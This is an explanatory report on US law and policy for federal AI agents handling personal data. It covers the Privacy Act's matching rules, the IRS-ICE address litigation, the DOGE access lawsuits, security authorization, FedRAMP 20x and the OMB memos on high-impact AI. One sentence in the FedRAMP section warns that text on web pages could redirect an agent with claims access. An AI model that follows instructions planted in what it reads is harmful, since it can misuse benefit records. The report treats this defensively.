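The statute requires a separate Federal Register notice of the match only when a state or other non-federal body takes part, but federal agencies commonly publish notices for matches with each other too. Agency B must account for the wage records it discloses. If A sends its claimants' names to B for lookup, A is also disclosing records, so it needs its own exception and must account for that disclosure.

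The most important protection comes after the comparison. Agency A cannot cut anyone's benefits based on a match until it has independently verified the information, notified the person and allowed time for a reply, normally 30 days. If the agent flags 2,000 people, A has to confirm for each of them how much income was involved, whether the person had access to it, and when. A board can waive this check for a narrow class of highly reliable benefit data, and there is an exception for threats to public health or safety. Agency B must also stop sending data if it has reason to believe A is skipping verification.

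It isn't clear whether another AI tool could do the verification. The statute requires "investigation and confirmation" but doesn't specify that a person must do it. Running the same agent on the same wage data again would not be independent, but using a separate tool that obtained pay records from the employer might be. The driver would be safer if a person reviewed the case, since both tools could make the same mistake about two people with similar names.

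Agreements last at most 18 months. A board can renew one for up to another year without a new review, but only if the program continues "without any change". Replacing a fixed matching program with an AI agent would presumably count as a change.

Comparing two sets of records could fall outside the Privacy Act's matching rules if one agency held both. The Act's definition of a match excludes those an agency conducts using only its own systems of records, as long as the purpose is not to take adverse action against federal personnel. Transferring the records to that agency would still need a legal basis, but the agency could then compare them without a matching agreement. This is an important consequence of the plans to consolidate federal databases.

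None of these steps is a technical barrier, so an agent with access to both databases could make the comparison before the paperwork was complete.

### Lawsuits and criminal penalties

A person can sue an agency for unlawfully refusing to show or correct a record, and subsection (g)(1)(D) of the Act also covers any other violation that has an adverse effect on an individual. Frazier thought the Act's civil claims probably did not fit the Education Department case because they applied in limited circumstances, such as those refusals, but subsection (g)(1)(D) is broader. Proving damages is a greater obstacle than finding a claim that fits.

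To recover damages, the person must show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully, which courts have read as something worse than gross negligence. An AI agent has no intent in the legal sense, so a court would have to look at the officials who deployed it and what they knew.

The Act provides at least $1,000 to a person entitled to recover, but two Supreme Court decisions greatly narrowed who qualifies. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Labor Department had put miners' Social Security numbers on documents it sent to other people. The Court held that a claimant must prove some actual damages to receive even the minimum.

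*FAA v. Cooper* (2012) arose after the Transportation Department and the Social Security Administration checked the records of about 45,000 pilots against disability files. The match showed that Stanmore Cooper had hidden an HIV diagnosis from aviation regulators. He sued over the emotional distress the disclosure caused. The Court held that "actual damages" means proven financial loss, so he could not recover for distress alone.

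If an agent leaked the bus driver's file and she lost sleep but no money, she would recover nothing under these decisions. If she proved a willful violation and a $300 loss from identity theft, she could recover $1,000 plus legal costs. The Act lets courts order an agency to correct a record or show it to its subject, but it has no similar provision for stopping an unlawful disclosure, so people who want to stop one generally have to sue under other laws.

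Criminal liability is also narrow. An officer or employee who willfully discloses a record, knowing that the law prohibits it, commits a misdemeanor and can be fined up to $5,000. The same maximum applies to an employee who willfully keeps a system of records without the required notice, and to anyone who knowingly obtains records under false pretenses. If an agent sends the driver's file to the wrong address and nobody intended it, probably no one has committed a crime.

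### Tax secrecy and the immigration address requests

Section 6103 of the tax code (26 U.S.C. 6103) keeps tax returns and related information confidential unless the code itself authorizes a disclosure. The IRS cannot create a new exception by announcing a routine use. Public Citizen, an advocacy group involved in the litigation, emphasizes that noncitizens have the same protection as citizens. If Agency B's figures came from tax records, Agency A's wage match would also fall under this section and would need one of the code's specific exceptions for benefit programs.

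One exception allows the Internal Revenue Service to help other agencies investigate crimes unrelated to tax. According to Parker Tax Pro Library, a written request must include the taxpayer's name and address, the tax periods, the criminal statute, and the specific reasons the information is or may be relevant. The recipients must be "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or proceeding, and they may use the information only for that purpose.

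In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under this exception. ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS mainly compared the name and Social Security number that ICE supplied with its own records, and released the address if they matched. The program did not compare the address that ICE supplied with any record, and accepted any five- or nine-digit number in that field as a ZIP code.

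The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, about 90 percent of them through this method. It later learned that some entries in ICE's address field were incomplete or read "Unknown Address". It estimated that this problem affected less than 5 percent of the disclosures, or at most about 2,360 people. The government told a judge that a single ICE employee had received all the responses.

The rulings in this litigation appear contradictory. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, Edwards (2026), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a refusal to block the agreement itself. The court found that the code clearly allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request. It did not decide whether the IRS had handled ICE's actual requests lawfully.

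That issue came up in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, where a district judge blocked the procedure in November 2025 and the same appeals court upheld the injunction on September 8, 2026. The appeals court found that the procedure likely broke the law because it neither required ICE to supply a real address nor limited the information to people personally and directly engaged in a case. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard's criticism that the practice "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

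The government argued that an investigation could begin with a high-level view of agency data, and that the injunction hindered law enforcement. Pillard called the complaint about law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court". The IRS can still disclose addresses if it strictly follows the statute and gives the advance notice the court ordered. The judges considered that notice reasonable because unlawful disclosures would be difficult or impossible to remedy, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

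A separate case in Massachusetts concerns the addresses that ICE already has. On February 5, 2026, Judge Indira Talwani barred ICE and its parent department from viewing, copying or using them. She found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of separating data for criminal investigations from data for possible civil enforcement, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The government appealed. At a hearing on October 7, the appeals judges sounded skeptical of its position, Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports. No ruling had been reported by early December.

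Both injunctions are preliminary, not final judgments. They show that judges can enforce precise statutory conditions, but the first order came after the IRS had released all 47,289 addresses. The penalties for unlawfully disclosing tax information are much heavier than those under the Privacy Act, but they did not prevent the releases. Willful disclosure can be a felony with up to five years in prison, and victims can seek $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure without proving financial loss, which *Cooper* requires under the Privacy Act.

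The accounts of the case describe ordinary automated matching, not an AI agent. An AI tool could easily have rejected "Unknown Address", so better software might have prevented some of the errors, but it could not have made one recipient personally engaged in tens of thousands of investigations. The district judge also read the statute to exclude people who merely pass taxpayer information along, which suggests that an AI agent collecting addresses for later distribution would not qualify either.

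### Proposals to change the Privacy Act

The main reform bill in the U.S. Senate is the *Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025*, which Ron Wyden and three other senators introduced on March 31, 2025. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill would define a record as any personal data that an agency processes. That would cover prompts in a service like USAi even if no one retrieves them by name. The bill would also protect everyone in the United States and limit disclosures to the minimum necessary.

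*Wyden, Markey, Merkley and Van Hollen Release Bill to Protect Americans* (2025), from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, presents the Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025 as a response to DOGE's access to government data. The bill would make it easier to sue officials and raise the penalties for violations. Most changes would take effect after two years, but they would apply immediately to actions involving DOGE, according to Congress.wiki's summary of the same name.

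The same summary raises the objection that terms such as "processed" and "reasonably linkable" would lead to litigation and complicate agencies' work. The concern is fair because almost every government email contains personal data. Stricter limits could also delay useful matches, such as the checks against death records that help Treasury stop improper payments. But the current retrieval test already leaves agencies unsure about AI tools and gives them a reason to avoid classifying a tool as a system of records.

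In the House, Democratic representative Lori Trahan set out a wider plan in February 2026. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (Trahan, 2026) proposes stronger enforcement, more resources for agencies' chief privacy officers and a place for privacy oversight within the legislative branch. Its central argument, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker unveils plan for sweeping overhaul of Privacy Act*, is that a law from 1974 can no longer protect people in an era of cloud computing, data brokers and AI. EPIC had supported the reform effort in comments to Trahan, favoring narrower exceptions for disclosure and rules for new technologies.

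The Privacy Act does not explicitly require an agency to delete data it has misused, or any tools or models built from that data. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, recommends that the law require agencies to delete all of these. Deleting a copied file is fairly simple if the agency knows where every copy is, but removing the driver's data from a model already trained on it is much harder and may mean retraining the model without her record.

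Wyden's bill has made no recorded progress since its introduction. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

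## What happened when access was challenged in court

Most of the states, unions and advocacy groups that sued over DOGE's access relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), because the Privacy Act is of little use for stopping a disclosure. The APA lets a court set aside an agency's action if it breaks another law or is arbitrary, for example because the agency ignored an obvious risk.

Judges issued several early orders against the government in 2025, and some of them changed how DOGE staff got access. But no judge in the six main cases appears to have issued a final judgment that the access was illegal. Much of the argument was about whether the plaintiffs could sue and whether they needed court protection before the case ended.

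### What a plaintiff has to show

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has a personal stake in it, a requirement called standing. The plaintiff must show a concrete injury, past or imminent, that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court assessed whether an injury was concrete by comparing it with those that courts have traditionally accepted. A credit reporting company had marked people as possible matches for names on a government list of national security threats. Those whose reports had gone to lenders could seek damages, but those whose files had stayed inside the company could not. The Court added that a substantial and imminent risk of harm may be enough for a plaintiff seeking a court order to prevent it.

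Suppose an official with no right to see the bus driver's file reads her bank details and tells nobody. She has lost no money, but she can still cite a traditional injury. American courts have long let people sue for "intrusion upon seclusion", which means prying into someone's private affairs in a way that would offend a reasonable person.

A plaintiff suing under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) must also challenge a final agency action. The agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must determine someone's rights or obligations or have other legal consequences. A letter ending a driver's pension qualifies, but a memo suggesting that someone review the pension does not.

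To get a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues, a plaintiff must show that she will probably win and that she will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, meaning harm that a final judgment could not repair. The court also weighs the public interest.

| Case and data | Court | Main rulings and grounds | Effect on DOGE access | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
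| *New York v. Trump*: Treasury payments | Southern District of New York | Feb. 21, 2025: injunction, because Treasury probably acted arbitrarily | Blocked from Feb. 8, 2025; one person admitted Apr. 11 and four more May 27; conditions for later staff | Judge dismissed the case Sept. 23, 2026 |
| *Alliance for Retired Americans v. Bessent*: Treasury payments | District of Columbia | Mar. 7, 2025: no irreparable harm; Mar. 5, 2026: no final agency action | Temporary limits in February 2025, ending Mar. 7 | Government won in the district court |
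| Teachers' union case: Education, Treasury and personnel data | Maryland, then Fourth Circuit | March 2025: injunction, because the government had not explained its need; August 2025: appeals panel canceled it | Blocked from March to Apr. 7, 2025 | Back in the district court |
| *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* | Maryland, then Fourth Circuit and Supreme Court | April 2025: injunction on privacy grounds; Apr. 10, 2026: appeals court canceled it for lack of irreparable harm | Limited from April to June 2025, when the Supreme Court suspended the order | Back in the district court, with an inquiry into compliance |
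| *AFGE v. OPM*: personnel data | Southern District of New York | June 2025: injunction; Dec. 19, 2025: new procedures did not end the dispute | Restricted from June 2025 | Plaintiffs sought judgment in April 2026; no ruling reported |
| *EPIC v. OPM*: Treasury and personnel data | Eastern District of Virginia | July 29, 2026: suit may proceed | No change from this ruling | Continuing |

### The New York case on Treasury payments

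Nineteen states sued on February 7, 2025, and got an emergency order the next day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*, Judge Paul Engelmayer barred everyone except qualified career staff from the payment systems and ordered anyone newly excluded to destroy any records they had obtained. The wording seemed to exclude even the Treasury Secretary until the court corrected it three days later.

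On February 21, Vargas (2025) granted a preliminary injunction in *State of New York v. Trump* on a fairly narrow ground. The states could not rely on the Privacy Act, because it protects individuals and the states had sued over the safety of their own bank details. But she found that Treasury had probably acted arbitrarily by rushing to give its DOGE team broad access, with little sign of training or vetting, even though its own staff had identified the risks. The government's lawyer blamed the urgency of the President's orders, but Vargas pointed out that the January order had allowed 30 days just to form the teams.

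The states also asked the judge to stop Treasury from building any process, automated or manual, to flag and pause payments for improper reasons. She refused because the injury they claimed was the exposure of their bank details, not lost funding, so the injunction restricted people but not software.

AI came up only briefly. The states alleged, relying largely on press reports, that DOGE might be feeding payment data into an outside AI system. The government submitted evidence rebutting this, and the allegation played no part in the injunction.

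Vargas gave Treasury a way to regain access, which required it to report on the team's training, vetting, legal appointments and reporting lines, and on the measures that limited the risk. Treasury officials supplied 12 sworn statements, totaling 54 pages, in support of a new team member, Ryan Wunderly. Vargas approved his access on April 11, about nine weeks after the emergency order.

In *New York v. Trump*, Vargas (2025) allowed four more people access on May 27 and set conditions for anyone who joined later. DOGE staff had to be properly hired Treasury employees who reported to Treasury officials, complete the training, pass the same vetting as other Treasury employees with such access, and work under the security measures described to the court. Treasury could decide for itself whether a newcomer qualified, since the judge saw little use in being its "de facto human resources officer".

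These conditions lasted almost 16 months. On September 23, 2026, Vargas dismissed the case. Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit* reports that she found the access claims moot because DOGE's dissolution had left no live dispute, and that the states had not alleged that any funding due to them was ultimately canceled. A preliminary injunction normally ends with the case. That same month, however, GAO observed that the DOGE Service and the agency teams could continue after the temporary organization ended. If a similar team appears at Treasury, the states will probably have to sue again.

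### The Washington case and final agency action

A retirees' group and two unions challenged the same Treasury access in Washington. The two sides agreed on temporary limits in February 2025, but Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ended them on March 7, when she denied a preliminary injunction. According to JURIST's *US judge declines to block DOGE team from Treasury data access*, she acknowledged Treasury's mistakes in setting up the access but saw no proof that those mistakes had caused improper disclosure outside the federal government or made it more likely.

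A year later the plaintiffs lost the case on a different point. In *Alliance for Retired Americans v. Bessent* (2026), Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that they had plausibly alleged standing but had not shown a final agency action. They had accused Treasury of sharing records with outsiders, but the evidence showed that Treasury had authorized only its own employees to see them. One former team member had emailed records to two people at the General Services Administration without authorization, but the judge found no sign that this was Treasury policy.

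Her reasoning depends on where the data goes. If Treasury adopted a policy of sharing records outside the department, the policy would probably count as final, because Treasury could not take the data back and the Privacy Act gives people rights over those disclosures. Giving its own employees access is usually routine and has few direct consequences for the public. If every such decision counted as final, judges might have to review a vast range of everyday choices.

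This reasoning has some merit, since large agencies change people's access all the time. But Kollar-Kotelly called the DOGE team's access "unprecedented", which makes it a poor example of routine administration. Her approach also lets an agency turn an outside disclosure into an internal one by hiring the recipient first. Vargas had treated the same Treasury plan as final agency action because the department had approved it and carried it out. The plan had also exposed the states' data to new people and new risks. Neither ruling binds other courts.

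Kollar-Kotelly noted that the Washington plaintiffs may still have remedies under the Privacy Act and the tax code if Treasury mishandles their members' information. She added that they might be able to sue under the APA if Treasury shares the data outside the department.

### The Maryland cases and the Supreme Court's stay

In March 2025, Judge Deborah Boardman in Baltimore blocked DOGE's access to personal data at the Education Department, Treasury and OPM. She found that the government had not adequately explained why DOGE needed the information. Fortune (2025) reported that a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended her order on April 7.

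The panel canceled the injunction altogether that August. It held that Boardman had abused her discretion by finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win on each issue, according to Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026). In the spring of 2026, the full court declined to rehear the case, which went back to Boardman's court.

This standard is hard to meet because a plaintiff has to win on every issue. If the issues were independent, a plaintiff with a 70 percent chance on each of standing, final agency action and the legality of the access would have about a 34 percent chance of winning on all three.

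In the Social Security case, a union and two other groups, which together represent 7 million people, obtained an injunction in April 2025. It allowed DOGE staff to see only anonymized data, and only if they had been trained and vetted, according to MeriTalk. On April 30, the full Fourth Circuit left the order in place while the government appealed. Judge Robert King wrote that DOGE had had broader access than nearly all SSA employees, and that the record showed no need for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025).

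In June 2025 the Supreme Court stayed the injunction, suspending it during the appeal without deciding the case. DOGE staff could then have access again.

On April 10, 2026, a divided Fourth Circuit canceled the injunction. The plaintiffs had not shown likely irreparable harm on the evidence available when the district judge issued it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) notes that the government conceded in January 2026 that DOGE associates may have improperly accessed SSA data, but this concession came nine months too late to support the injunction.

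The suit continued after the ruling. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that in June 2026 the Maryland judge refused to withdraw an order letting the plaintiffs gather evidence on whether DOGE violated her restrictions. A court can forbid access, but it can't log in to the agency's systems, so it depends on others to tell it whether anyone disobeyed.

### The personnel records and Virginia cases

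Unions also sued in New York over OPM's personnel records, and Judge Denise Cote issued a preliminary injunction in June 2025. OPM later argued that its new compliance procedures had made the claims moot. Cote rejected that argument in December, saying the suit was "unlikely to be mooted by the government creating more procedures", according to Purifoy in *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. But she refused the union's request for more evidence about OPM's current security and how DOGE had used the data.

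In April 2026 Judge Cote unsealed the names of 16 DOGE staff, according to Law360's *Judge Grants Motion To Unseal Names Of DOGE Agents In Privacy Act* (2026). In a brief that month, the plaintiffs' lawyers, who include the digital rights group EFF (2026), argued that many of the staff were in practice working for other agencies when they received the records. If Cote accepts this, OPM will find it harder to describe the access as internal.

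The Virginia case has moved more slowly. EPIC and a federal employee sued Treasury, OPM and DOGE in February 2025, and the government asked the court to dismiss their eight claims. Judge Rossie Alston of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia refused on July 29, 2026, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*. The government conceded that the full Fourth Circuit had rejected its argument on standing in the Social Security case. Alston had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so he made no finding that anyone broke the law.

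A separate class action in Washington seeks damages instead of an order about access. The federal employees who sued pointed to money they had spent on identity theft protection after hearing about DOGE's access to show the financial loss that *Cooper* requires. In March 2026 a judge held that this was enough for the case to proceed, according to Mealey's *Class Action DOGE Data Privacy Suit Survives Dismissal Motion* (2026). Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid* reports that he declined to reconsider in August. If other judges agree, the bus driver might be able to claim the cost of a credit monitoring subscription even if nobody misused her data, but she would also have to prove a willful violation.

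### Whether access alone is a harm

The judges in these cases have mostly accepted that improper access can count as an injury for standing. They disagree about whether that injury is serious enough to justify an early order.

Vargas relied on decisions in New York's appeals circuit that treat a risk of exposing personal data as irreparable harm. In her view, poor vetting and training created that risk, so the states did not have to wait for a leak. Kollar-Kotelly applied a stricter test from the appeals court in Washington, which requires the threatened harm to be "certain and great". Worry about a leak was not enough unless the leak was likely. She added that she "would not hesitate" to find irreparable harm if the government was about to publish the data or share it outside the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Can Keep Access to Treasury Payment Systems, Court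 Says* (2025).

The stricter test is reasonable for a supervised employee who looks at a few records. Clerks read such files every day, and one more trained reader doesn't obviously endanger the person in the file so much that a court must step in at once. But the test works badly for someone who can copy or send data in bulk, because plaintiffs seldom learn of a leak before it happens. In February 2025, Treasury's lawyer told Judge Vargas that a DOGE team member had emailed people outside the department. Treasury didn't know whether the emails contained sensitive data, so the plaintiffs could hardly have known either.

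None of these rulings settles whether people can sue when an AI tool scans their files but no person opens them. If a tool scanned 100,000 pension files this way, the government could compare them to the *TransUnion* files that never left the company. The pensioners would have a better chance if they asked for an order against future exposure, since a substantial risk can support that. They would still need evidence of the risk, such as evidence that the tool sends text to an outside service or has a record of mistakes.

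### What the early orders achieved

The early orders delayed DOGE's access and set conditions for it, but did not block it permanently. The delay gave Treasury time to train people and check their backgrounds, which it could have done before letting them in. The judge also knew the name of each person she admitted, but the court lost that check on newcomers once she let Treasury apply the conditions itself.

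The sworn accounts may have been just as valuable. In the New York case, they revealed the mistaken write access within weeks, long before GAO published its audit. They also showed that Treasury was still reviewing the employee's activity logs more than a week after he resigned. In the Washington case, the plaintiffs obtained sworn written answers describing the unauthorized email to the General Services Administration.

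Treasury's statement dated the write access to February 5, 2025, while GAO later found that it occurred between January 31 and February 1. The two may have been describing different episodes, but either way the court did not have complete information when it ruled. A court order also could not undo what people had already seen. Engelmayer told people to destroy their copies, but he had to rely on them to comply.

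### An AI agent approved in an unpublished decision

In New York, the government argued that the states had no final action to challenge because they could not produce a written policy. Vargas rejected this, reasoning that an agency's decision can be final if the agency has made it and put it into effect, even if nobody wrote it down. Suppose SSA gives an AI agent an account that can read every pension file, but publishes no rule and records the approval only in an internal email. On that reasoning, a pensioner could challenge the AI agent's access once SSA switched it on, provided she could show that it had real consequences, such as a greater risk to her data.

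Under Kollar-Kotelly's reasoning, publication would matter less than who receives the records. If the agent runs on SSA's own computers and reports only to SSA employees, the agency will argue that the access is internal and that courts cannot review it under the APA. If a vendor or another agency receives the files, the decision is more likely to count as final agency action. The pensioner could reply that Kollar-Kotelly relied on the Privacy Act's exception for officers and employees, and an agent is neither. SSA would answer that its employees are the real users. No judge in these cases had to choose between those arguments.

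Learning that an AI agent has access may be harder than winning a court challenge to it. The states sued less than three weeks after the DOGE team arrived at Treasury, because its arrival was national news. A new software account would attract much less attention. The driver might learn of it only when a mistake stopped her pension. She could challenge the decision to stop it, since ending a benefit has obvious legal consequences, but she would already have missed a payment.

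An order modeled on the one in New York might not help her either. The New York order restricted any DOGE-affiliated "employee, officer or contractor" and set conditions that only a person can meet, such as holding a Treasury job. An approved employee who let an agent use their credentials might not have violated it. An agency could also retire the agent before the judge ruled, argue that the case was moot, and introduce a replacement under another name. Cote's ruling on OPM's new procedures suggests that a judge might recognize this as evasion, but the pensioner would first have to discover the replacement.

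## Reviews an AI tool must pass before it handles agency data

People who don't know that an AI agent can open their files can't challenge its access in court, so they depend on the checks an agency makes before switching it on. Suppose a government pension office wants an agent to process changes of address and bank account. The agent would run on a vendor's cloud service and write directly to the claims database. The office would need a privacy impact assessment, a security authorization, a review of the cloud service, and a contract limiting what the vendor does with the data. If the agent's output would largely determine what happens to people, rules specific to AI would also apply.

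### Security authorization

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes agency heads responsible for protecting their agencies' information and computer systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies' data, security and AI use, requires a senior official to authorize each system before it goes into service. OMB memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), confirms that this requirement covers AI systems, whether the agency runs them or a vendor runs them on its behalf.

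The office first rates how much harm would follow if the system failed to protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its data. Each of the three is rated low (limited harm), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic), and the highest rating normally applies to the whole system. A leak of some bank details might rate moderate for confidentiality. But if false changes could divert thousands of pensions, integrity might rate high, and the office would have to treat the whole system as high.

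The rating determines which safeguards the office starts with from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the federal standards institute, NIST. The catalogue includes event logging, penetration testing and least privilege, which limits each user or program to the access its task requires. The office adapts the safeguards to its system and implements them, and assessors test whether they work. A named official then reviews the results and either refuses or signs an authorization to operate, accepting the remaining risk on the agency's behalf by signing.

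Requiring an official's signature is useful because it comes before any harm and makes one person answerable. However, the law sets no maximum risk, so the official may accept a serious weakness if the benefits seem to justify it. The official also works for the agency head and, under pressure like that of the January 2025 order, can sign quickly without breaking any rule.

Agents are also harder to test than ordinary software. Testers can confirm that the pension agent's account can't open tax files, but they can't try every sentence that a claimant's letter might contain. An authorization is therefore more convincing when it relies on limits outside the model, such as a cap on how many bank accounts the agent can change in an hour. An agent that uses a clerk's login still needs an authorization, but the claims database may not detect that a new system is connecting, and it wouldn't stop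 the agent from running without one.

### FedRAMP and the fast route for cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the program finalized the rules for a faster route, called 20x, in June 2026. Vendors on this route show their security with measurable indicators instead of relying only on written descriptions.

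Of the four classes, Class A is a new entry level, and B, C and D correspond roughly to the old low, moderate and high levels. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that by early November 2026, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had become the first company with a full Class C certification under the new rules. ChatGPT had a pilot certification in Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government had one in Class B. Nearly 100 other products had started the process. None had reached Class D this way, so an agency couldn't yet use that route to find an AI service for a system rated high.

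A certification covers the vendor's service but not how an agency connects it to its own data. A Class C certificate would be evidence that the vendor protects its servers, but the pension office could still mistakenly give the agent write access to every claim. Perplexity's certified product includes live web search, so it reads pages written by strangers. The agency needs to assess, in its own authorization, whether text on those pages could redirect an agent with access to claims.

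Long waits for approval strengthen the case for faster reviews. FedRAMP took more than 17 months after announcing 20x to issue the first Class A certification, and employees who can't get an approved tool may be tempted to paste records into a personal account. But FedRAMP acknowledges that it lacks the data to show how widely agencies have used the pilot products, which would also make it difficult to judge how well the faster checks work in practice.

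### Limits on what vendors may do with the data

M-25-22 requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Vendors may collect and keep agency data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it. The agency must involve its senior privacy official early if the tool will handle personal data.

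The memo also requires an agency that runs its own evaluation to use data that the vendor can't see and that resembles what the tool will handle in service. This prevents the vendor from tuning the product to the test. The contract must let the agency keep checking performance after launch. But OMB only encourages agencies to require that a vendor meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and agencies need only consider asking for notice of new features. Such updates could matter a great deal for an agent, because a model that behaved well before an upgrade may choose different steps afterward.

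These terms apply to contracts solicited on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that an agency exercises an option to extend after that date. They probably didn't apply at first to the cheap ChatGPT and Gemini deals announced that August. They also exclude common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. The terms don't protect the driver if a clerk uses a personal chatbot account, because the agency has no contract with that vendor to enforce.

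OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* added to the contract rules in December 2025. It mainly concerns whether language models give truthful and politically neutral answers. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, vendors must supply documents describing how they trained a model and how it scored on tests of accuracy and bias. These documents could help the pension office choose a model, but they have little bearing on what the model may open or change. None of the memos on the White House list, which runs to June 24, 2026, mentions AI agents in its title.

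### Extra rules for high-impact AI

OMB issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), on the same day as M-25-22. It covers AI with any degree of autonomy, so it applies to agents, but it has no separate rules for them. Its main requirements apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit and detecting benefit fraud.

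An agent that changed pensioners' bank accounts by itself would almost certainly qualify. Before launch, the office would have to test it in realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and possible effects on the public. Someone at the agency who had not helped develop the agent would review the assessment, and the official accepting the risk would have to see the reviewer's comments before signing.

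Once the agent was running, the office would have to monitor it, train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight. Where practicable, it would also need a fail-safe, such as holding a changed bank account until the pensioner confirms it. People harmed by the agent's decisions should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The office would also have to let users and the public give feedback. Oversight may be difficult to staff. In October 2026 an Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

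M-25-21 mainly covers decisions rather than access to data. OMB's definition of "risks from the use of AI" leaves out the privacy and security of the data that goes into a model, though the impact assessment must still cover effects on privacy. An agent that can read every pension file but only writes summaries might therefore fall outside the high-impact rules. Its security authorization and the privacy laws would then be the main checks on it.

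The memo also does not cover software that follows only rules written by people, so it appears to exclude SSA's program for recording state death reports. That program's errors can be just as harmful.

### Pilots and waivers

Pilot programs are exempt from the high-impact rules if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. The agency must still follow the rules where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. The memo doesn't define "limited", so an agent handling bank changes for 5,000 pensioners over six months might count as a pilot, even though those pensioners would face the same risk of a missed payment as after a full launch.

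The Chief AI Officer can also waive individual requirements for a particular tool. The officer must conclude in writing that complying would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which can conflict with deciding whether to waive safeguards.

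The agency must publish a summary of each waiver. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an agency that withholds a tool from its public inventory to still disclose how many such tools have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each, so outsiders would at least know that an exception existed. But M-25-21 itself creates no rights for the public, so the driver couldn't sue simply because the agency had ignored the memo.

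### What agencies reported by the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the rules for high-impact AI or stop using it. The latest government-wide inventory, published eleven days later, lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before. About half were in operation or being piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

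FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared agencies' updated inventories and asked 28 agencies what they had done. The results were uneven:

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Answered all the compliance questions; retired four other uses or moved them back to development |
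| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance |
| NASA | 1 | Independent review not completed; monitoring plans unfinished |
| State | 2 | Some requirements met; no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Not all requirements met; removed the label from a records system |
| Energy | None deployed after relabeling | Removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot tools |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Not updated | No new public inventory |

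The deadline seems to have had some effect, since the VA took four tools out of service. The VA also labeled far more tools high-impact than most agencies did. Figures in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* imply that the department reported about 370 AI uses in all, so roughly a quarter were both high-impact and deployed. A low count at another agency could mean that it uses AI cautiously or that it applies the label sparingly.

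Most agencies' inventories didn't mention waivers, and the Energy Department was one of the few with a waiver in use, according to FedScoop. The waiver covered a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had waived the independent review even though it classified the tool as not high-impact, which should have made a waiver unnecessary. M-25-21 has no procedure for extending the deadline, so an agency that was running late could seek a waiver, stop using the tool or change its classification.

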